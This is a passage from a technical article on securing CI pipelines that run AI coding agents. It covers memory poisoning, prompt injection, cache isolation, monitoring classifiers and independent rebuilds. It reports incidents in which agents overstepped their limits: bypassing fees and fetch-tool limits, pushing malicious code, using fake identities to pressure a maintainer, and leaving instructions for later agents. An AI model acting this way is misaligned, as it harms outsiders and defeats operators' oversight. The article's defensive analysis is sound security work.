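A "memory" can include a script that a later run might execute, because all file types are allowed by default. An author can restrict it to text formats, and probably should. When threat detection is on, both forms of memory save an agent's changes only after the scan passes.

By default, only later runs of the same workflow restore a cache memory, so the run that reads it usually has the same rights as the run that wrote it. A workflow's author can extend access to the whole repository. Repo memory is easier to share, and GitHub's *memory ops* suggests sharing it. In its example, one workflow collects statistics every six hours and saves them on a branch, and other workflows read them by using the same branch name.

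Cache memory can also keep notes apart by trust level. An author can set the least trusted GitHub content that the agent may see, and a gateway removes anything below that level before the agent reads it. As GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains, this is the counterpart of the restrictions on the agent's output. There are four levels to choose from:

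- `merged` admits only content that is already part of the main branch.
- `approved` adds content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators.
- `unapproved` adds content from outside contributors.
- `none` admits everyone's content, including that of complete strangers.

The run's memory then has the same level. A run can read notes from its own level and from higher ones, but it can write only to its own. An agent at `none` can read every note, while one at `merged` cannot read notes written at the other three levels. GitHub's specification presents this as the Bell-LaPadula model, but the rule GitHub applies is Biba's. Bell-LaPadula is about keeping secrets and allows a less trusted program to write upward.

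These levels help with scheduled agents, which the June cache rule treats as trusted even when they read strangers' issues. An agent has to run at `none` to see those issues, so its notes stay at that level. The main limitation is that the gateway filters only content from GitHub. An agent at `approved` that also reads web pages could still pick up a stranger's instructions there and save them among the `approved` notes.

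The separation isn't on by default, either. If the author hasn't chosen a level, GitHub automatically lets the agent see only `approved` content in public repositories, but applies no limit in private and internal ones. The memory's level depends on the author's configuration. If no level is set there, the notes are stored under `none` according to the specification, apparently even in a public repository where the automatic limit applies. All runs of that workflow then share one pool of notes.

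Teams that used cache memory before GitHub introduced the levels would also be safer deleting their old notes before they upgrade. GitHub says these notes have no record of who wrote them, yet the specification calls for importing any leftover files at `merged`, the highest level.

GitHub's June cache rule adds some protection, because an agent started by a stranger's issue should be unable to save cache memory on the default branch. The rule doesn't apply to repo memory, which is outside the cache service.

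### Why poisoned memory is harder to detect

If a team suspects that a cached package is not genuine, it can check the package against a hash in the lockfile, download another copy, or rebuild it from source. It can compare an instruction file with the version a maintainer reviewed. A memory has no reference copy, because the agent wrote it from its own conclusions about what it read, and nobody knew beforehand what it should contain.

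The reader of a memory can therefore use only two of the three grounds for trusting a cache entry. It can trust the memory because only certain runs could have written it, or because somebody signed it. Recomputing the memory isn't a useful check, since a second agent with the same material would probably write something different without either agent being wrong.

Hashes and signatures still work on memory, but they don't show whether a note is true. The label on a GitHub cache memory includes a hash of the workflow's trust policy. If the policy changes, the agent starts with a fresh memory, but a false note written under the same policy still has a valid label. GitHub signs each change to repo memory and marks it "Verified", which shows only that the change came through GitHub's own service.

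Repo memory is preferable for anything important because its version history helps to show when a note changed and which run changed it, although it can't show which version is right. With cache memory, an investigator may have no earlier entry to look at, because GitHub's routine clean-up deletes all but the latest entry in each group.

Some notes are easier to check than others. If an agent records that a function is slow, it can include the file and line for a later agent to inspect. A note that the maintainers have agreed to ignore a failing security test can't be checked against the code, and it is much more dangerous if false. A privileged agent could refuse to act on such notes unless they link to a decision by a named person.

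An agent's poisoned memory is also harder to clean up than a poisoned package, which a team can replace with the real one within minutes. If the team deletes the memory, it loses everything the agent had legitimately learned. To remove only the false notes, somebody has to read every note, including later ones that the agent may have based on the false ones.

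## Which controls hold when the agent itself cannot be trusted?

In the attacks on Cline and TanStack, an outsider supplied the text or code that did the damage. But in tests in 2026, agents sometimes crossed limits without any outsider telling them to, which suggests that an agent can be unsafe even if it reads only what its own team has written. Some popular precautions, such as filtering what the agent reads, do nothing to prevent this.

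### Misled agents and self-directed ones

A misled agent follows an instruction that somebody planted in the material it reads. A self-directed agent goes beyond what its operator allowed, usually because that helps it finish the operator's task. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries list the two as separate risks. Their example of an unintended shortcut is an agent that has to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

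Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident: Claude bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, used link shorteners to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

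The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a more serious case. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

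These runs are a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would do this. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional test.

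That uncertainty may not excuse much of the behavior. In an assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The company thinks such actions are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases were much milder, which is consistent with that view.

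An agent could poison a build cache without anybody intending it, though none of the behaviors that AISI highlights or the categories that Anthropic lists involves one. Suppose the issue-labelling agent in the two-job repository tries to reproduce a bug, traces the fault to an installed package, and edits the package to test a fix. If the job then saves its package folder to a cache that the nightly release reads, the release will contain an edit no maintainer has seen. The effect on the release is the same whether a stranger misled the agent, the agent overstepped its task, or it was careless. Biba's rule applies in all three cases because it depends only on who could write the file.

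AISI also found that runs meant to be separate shared state through GitHub, a public website. One agent posted public messages there with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. The sandboxes held, and no agent tried to break out of one. A self-directed agent can therefore produce the text that misleads another.

### What each control relies on

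A control can rely on the agent, the harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), or the platform that supplies the machines, caches and credentials.

| Control | Relies on | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and refusals | Agent | Nothing, but it improves the odds | The model recognizes every danger | Almost none | Everything the job can reach |
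| Input filters | Agent, for whatever gets through | Nothing, but fewer planted instructions arrive | The filter recognizes hostile text | Some honest reports get lost | The same, including self-directed actions |
| Tool limits | Harness | The model can request only the listed actions | No tool can do more than the team intended | The agent can't do some useful work | Misuse of the permitted tools |
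| Read-only or no cache for the agent | Platform | The agent's job adds nothing to the cache | The agent can't change the setting | Somewhat slower runs | Artifacts, reused machines and memory |
| Separate cache namespace | Platform | The release restores only what release jobs saved | The platform enforces the separation | More storage and repeated work | Later releases, if one release saves a false entry |
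| Fresh release build | Platform | No cached or leftover files enter the release | The machine is new and the build verifies its downloads | Longer releases | Harmful source code and dependencies |
| Separate publishing identity | Platform and registry | A nightly job can't publish a production version | The registry ties each identity to one package or publisher | A second package to maintain | People who install nightly versions |

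### Instructions, filters and refusals

A team can tell its agent to ignore any instructions it finds in issues, and the model's training may lead it to refuse harmful ones. Both help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model refuses 99% of planted instructions and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one message will probably refuse a copy of it, but the attacker can reword the message after each failure.

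An input filter removes suspicious text before the agent sees it, but the agent still has to cope with whatever the filter misses. A filter also doesn't help when an agent oversteps on its own, because there is no hostile text to remove. Filtering by author, as GitHub's integrity levels do, is more reliable than filtering by content, because a stranger can reword a message much more easily than they can become a maintainer. However, it would hide most issues from an agent that is supposed to sort them.

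It still makes sense to state an agent's limits in its prompt. AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people, because it previously wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Adding them takes little effort and might prevent some accidents, but AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

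### Tool limits in the harness

An agent that can only read files and propose a label can't edit a package folder, whatever it has read. Tool limits are therefore much stronger than instructions, provided each tool does no more than the team thinks it does. A tool that runs the project's tests will run whatever the test files contain, so an agent that can also edit those files effectively has a shell. Claude's use of link shorteners is a milder example of the same problem, since it got around its fetch tool's limits with other permitted requests.

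A harness can also watch for dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A classifier doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but it has to recognize an action as an escape attempt. An edit to a package folder that the agent is allowed to change probably won't look like one. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find models exploiting various mistakes in how people had configured the sandboxes, although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. A cache shared with a release process is also a configuration mistake, and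 a team is more likely to find it by reviewing its own settings than by watching the agent.

### Limits that the platform enforces

If the cache service rejects writes from the agent's job, the limit holds even when the agent controls everything on its machine. The team still has to trust the service and keep the agent from changing the workflow file that sets the limit.

A separate cache namespace suits teams that need caching in their release builds. Only release jobs can write to the release's cache, so an agent's files never enter it. A separate prefix for cache keys isn't enough, because any job that can write to the same store can use that prefix. On GitHub, the simplest way to separate the caches is to build releases in their own repository, which has its own cache. One release can still poison later ones. If Monday's build installs a malicious package and saves it to the cache, Friday's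 build may restore that package after everyone else has stopped using it.

A fresh release build avoids that problem by restoring nothing. It still has to download its packages, and it should check each one against the hash in the lockfile.

Separate publishing identities limit how many people false files can reach, but don't keep those files out of a build. That limit would have mattered a great deal at Cline, where the nightly credentials also worked for production. Part of the burden falls on users, who have to install the nightly version as a separate product.

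### A safer version of the two jobs

The two-job repository from the beginning, with an agent that labels issues and a nightly job that publishes releases, could combine these controls as follows:

- The agent's job runs on a new machine with `cache-mode: none`. Its only secret is a key for its language model, with a spending limit.
- The agent can read the issue and the code, and propose a label. A separate job that doesn't use a model attaches the label if it is on a fixed list.
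- The nightly build also starts on a new machine. It restores no cache, takes no artifacts from the agent's job, and has no permission to obtain a publishing identity.
- A publishing job receives the finished package, runs none of the project's code, and publishes the package with an identity token that works only for nightly versions.
- Production releases use the same steps with a different package name and identity, and a person approves each one.
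- A maintainer has to review every change to the workflow files, including changes that an agent proposes.

Ordinary tests can keep their cache, which a build of the main branch fills after each accepted change. If the agent needs to reproduce bugs, the team can give it a shell and let it download its packages each time. The cache restriction matters more with a shell, because the agent can change any file its job can write.

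At TanStack, false files in the build published packages directly. Separating the build from publishing would prevent that, but false files could still alter the package being built.

If a stranger misleads this agent, it might attach the wrong label or leak the model key, which the stranger could use to exhaust the model budget. If the agent edits a package to test a fix, the edit is lost when the machine is deleted. Neither outcome depends on what started the agent, so moving it to a nightly schedule wouldn't give it a route to the release.

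A team that will make only one of these changes should stop the nightly build from reading a cache. Removing the agent's cache access is a good second step because other jobs may also hold credentials, like the scheduled job that exposed the Angular bot's access token. Neither step protects against a harmful code change that an agent proposes and a maintainer merges.

### Are uncached releases too slow?

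The available figures don't show that this arrangement would slow releases much for most projects. Khan estimated that it would add only a few minutes to each Cline release, most release jobs in Hasan and colleagues' sample already ran without a cache, and caching didn't speed up builds for most of the adopters that Ghaleb and colleagues studied. These figures can't predict the delay for a particular release, but a team can measure it by running its own release with and without a cache a few times.

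A job on a new machine also has to download the cache. TanStack's false entry was 1.1 GB, and restoring a file that size takes time. The cache saves only the difference between the time to fetch one large file and the time to fetch and install many small ones, which may not be much for a typical JavaScript project.

The objection is stronger for projects that take hours to compile and for urgent security fixes that must ship the same afternoon. In those cases, a release-only cache or a trusted remote execution service would be a reasonable compromise. Otherwise, official advice favors the slower build. TinyFish quotes the five countries' agencies telling organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices mature.

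### Watching what reaches the registry

Malicious packages appeared on npm during two TanStack release runs, both of which failed. SLSA's maintainers point out that standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. They recommend an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, and say such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours.

For TanStack, that seems generous. Its maintainers began responding about 40 minutes after the first malicious package appeared, so an instant alert could have saved them at most that much time. But they started that quickly because outsiders helped, and a less popular project can't count on such help.

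An alert for failed runs would still have missed the unauthorized version of Cline, which didn't come from a release run. A better rule is to alert someone whenever a new version appears in the registry without a successful run that was supposed to publish it. This would have caught both incidents. The check should run outside the release workflow, so that code inside a release job can't switch it off.

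AISI's experience shows the value of purpose-built monitoring. Its agents misbehaved between July 25 and July 28, and AISI noticed only on the last day, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding monitoring that tracks evaluations as they run and can block an action.

A patient attacker could still pass the registry check. If the false files change the package without affecting the tests, the run succeeds and the normal publishing step uploads the result. The registry then shows one expected version from one successful run. To detect the change, somebody has to compare the package with what the source code should have produced.

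### Rebuilding a release independently

An independent rebuilder starts from the source version named in the release's provenance record. It uses the same compiler version, lockfile and build instructions, but its own machine and downloads. It then hashes the published package and its rebuilt one, and if the hashes match, the packages are the same. An attacker who poisoned the original project's cache would have to interfere with the rebuilder in exactly the same way to go unnoticed.

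The rebuilder must not restore anything from the original project's cache. If it did, it could copy the false files into its own package and report a match.

The comparison also requires a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same bytes each time it is run with the same source, tools and instructions. Many builds aren't reproducible because they include timestamps or process files in whatever order the machine lists them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one release in 1,000 is poisoned and 10% of honest builds differ for harmless reasons. Out of 1,000 comparisons, about 101 will fail, and only one of those failures will come from a poisoned release. A team that traces a few dozen failures to timestamps will soon stop investigating them.

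Comparing the packages file by file makes this more manageable. A reviewer can dismiss a different date fairly quickly but would struggle to find an innocent reason for a new installation script. Cline compared its releases with its source code once, in its February audit. The same comparison after each release would have exposed version 2.3.0.

Users can also install a rebuilder's package instead of the original, even if the build isn't reproducible. SLSA's maintainers explain that a poisoned cache at the original project doesn't affect a rebuilder with its own isolated machines. Users must then trust the rebuilder, which might be slower to publish urgent fixes. Few organizations can check the records for every package they depend on, so the maintainers also suggest that a trusted verifier examine the evidence and publish one signed summary for others to use.

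Rebuilding can't detect a fault that both builds share. A harmful change in the source code will be in both builds. If both download the same malicious dependency, as they could easily have done on May 11, their hashes will still match.

### Why rebuilding a sample is weak

Rebuilding every cache entry costs about as much as not having a cache, so a team might rebuild only a random share, p. A poisoned entry escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. If there are m poisoned entries and the team selects each entry independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

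1 − (1 − p)^m

| Share rebuilt | 1 poisoned entry | 3 poisoned entries | 14 poisoned entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

The first column of results matters most because an attacker may need only one poisoned entry, and TanStack's postmortem confirmed only one. To have a 95% chance of catching it, a team has to rebuild 95% of the cache, which leaves little reason to keep a cache.

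These figures are also optimistic because they assume that the rebuild always reveals the problem and that the attacker can't predict which entries the team will check. If a false entry stays in the cache and the team draws a new 5% sample every night, the chance of having caught it after 14 nights is again 51%, but the nightly release may have published it on the first night.

Sampling is better at finding faults that affect many entries. If a cache key omits an input that half the build depends on, even a small sample of rebuilds on a different machine should turn up wrong results. This could be worth the computing time for a large Bazel cache with thousands of small build steps. But the nightly job in the two-job repository may restore only one folder of packages, and checking that folder properly means reinstalling the packages, which a fresh build does anyway.

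### What official guidance covers

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners announced joint guidance on May 1. Its discussion of privilege, design and behavior risks doesn't mention build caches. The most closely related passage is a warning about poor segmentation between agents' environments. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a component of an agent that sorts customer support tickets, then moves on to neighboring agents that handle billing and refunds.

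That scenario is close to the two-job repository, except that the attacker moves directly from one environment to the next. A team that put its agent and its release on separate machines, as Cline had, could reasonably believe it had followed the advice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may accept false output from other agents as true. This describes shared memory fairly well, and it would cover a cache too if readers thought of a cached package as an agent's output.

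The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Cline's issue-labelling job was dangerous because it had access to the cache, even though the task itself was low-risk and Cline presumably saw it that way. A team should therefore judge the risk by what the agent's job can write and who reads it, as well as by the task.

Later Australian advice is a little more specific. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended minimal permissions, continuous monitoring, and human approval for high-impact actions. The fuller list in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds isolating agents and "strict controls over interactions between systems and environments". Sharing a cache is one such interaction, though a reader unfamiliar with the problem might not think of it.

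On August 11, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that poorly enforced boundaries make unexpected actions more likely, and again recommended that a person review and approve what agents do. Human review worked in AISI's case because the malicious code was in the change the maintainer was examining. It works much less well for a cache. The TanStack maintainer who merged two ordinary fixes on May 11 could have read every line of both without seeing the packages the release was about to restore from the cache.
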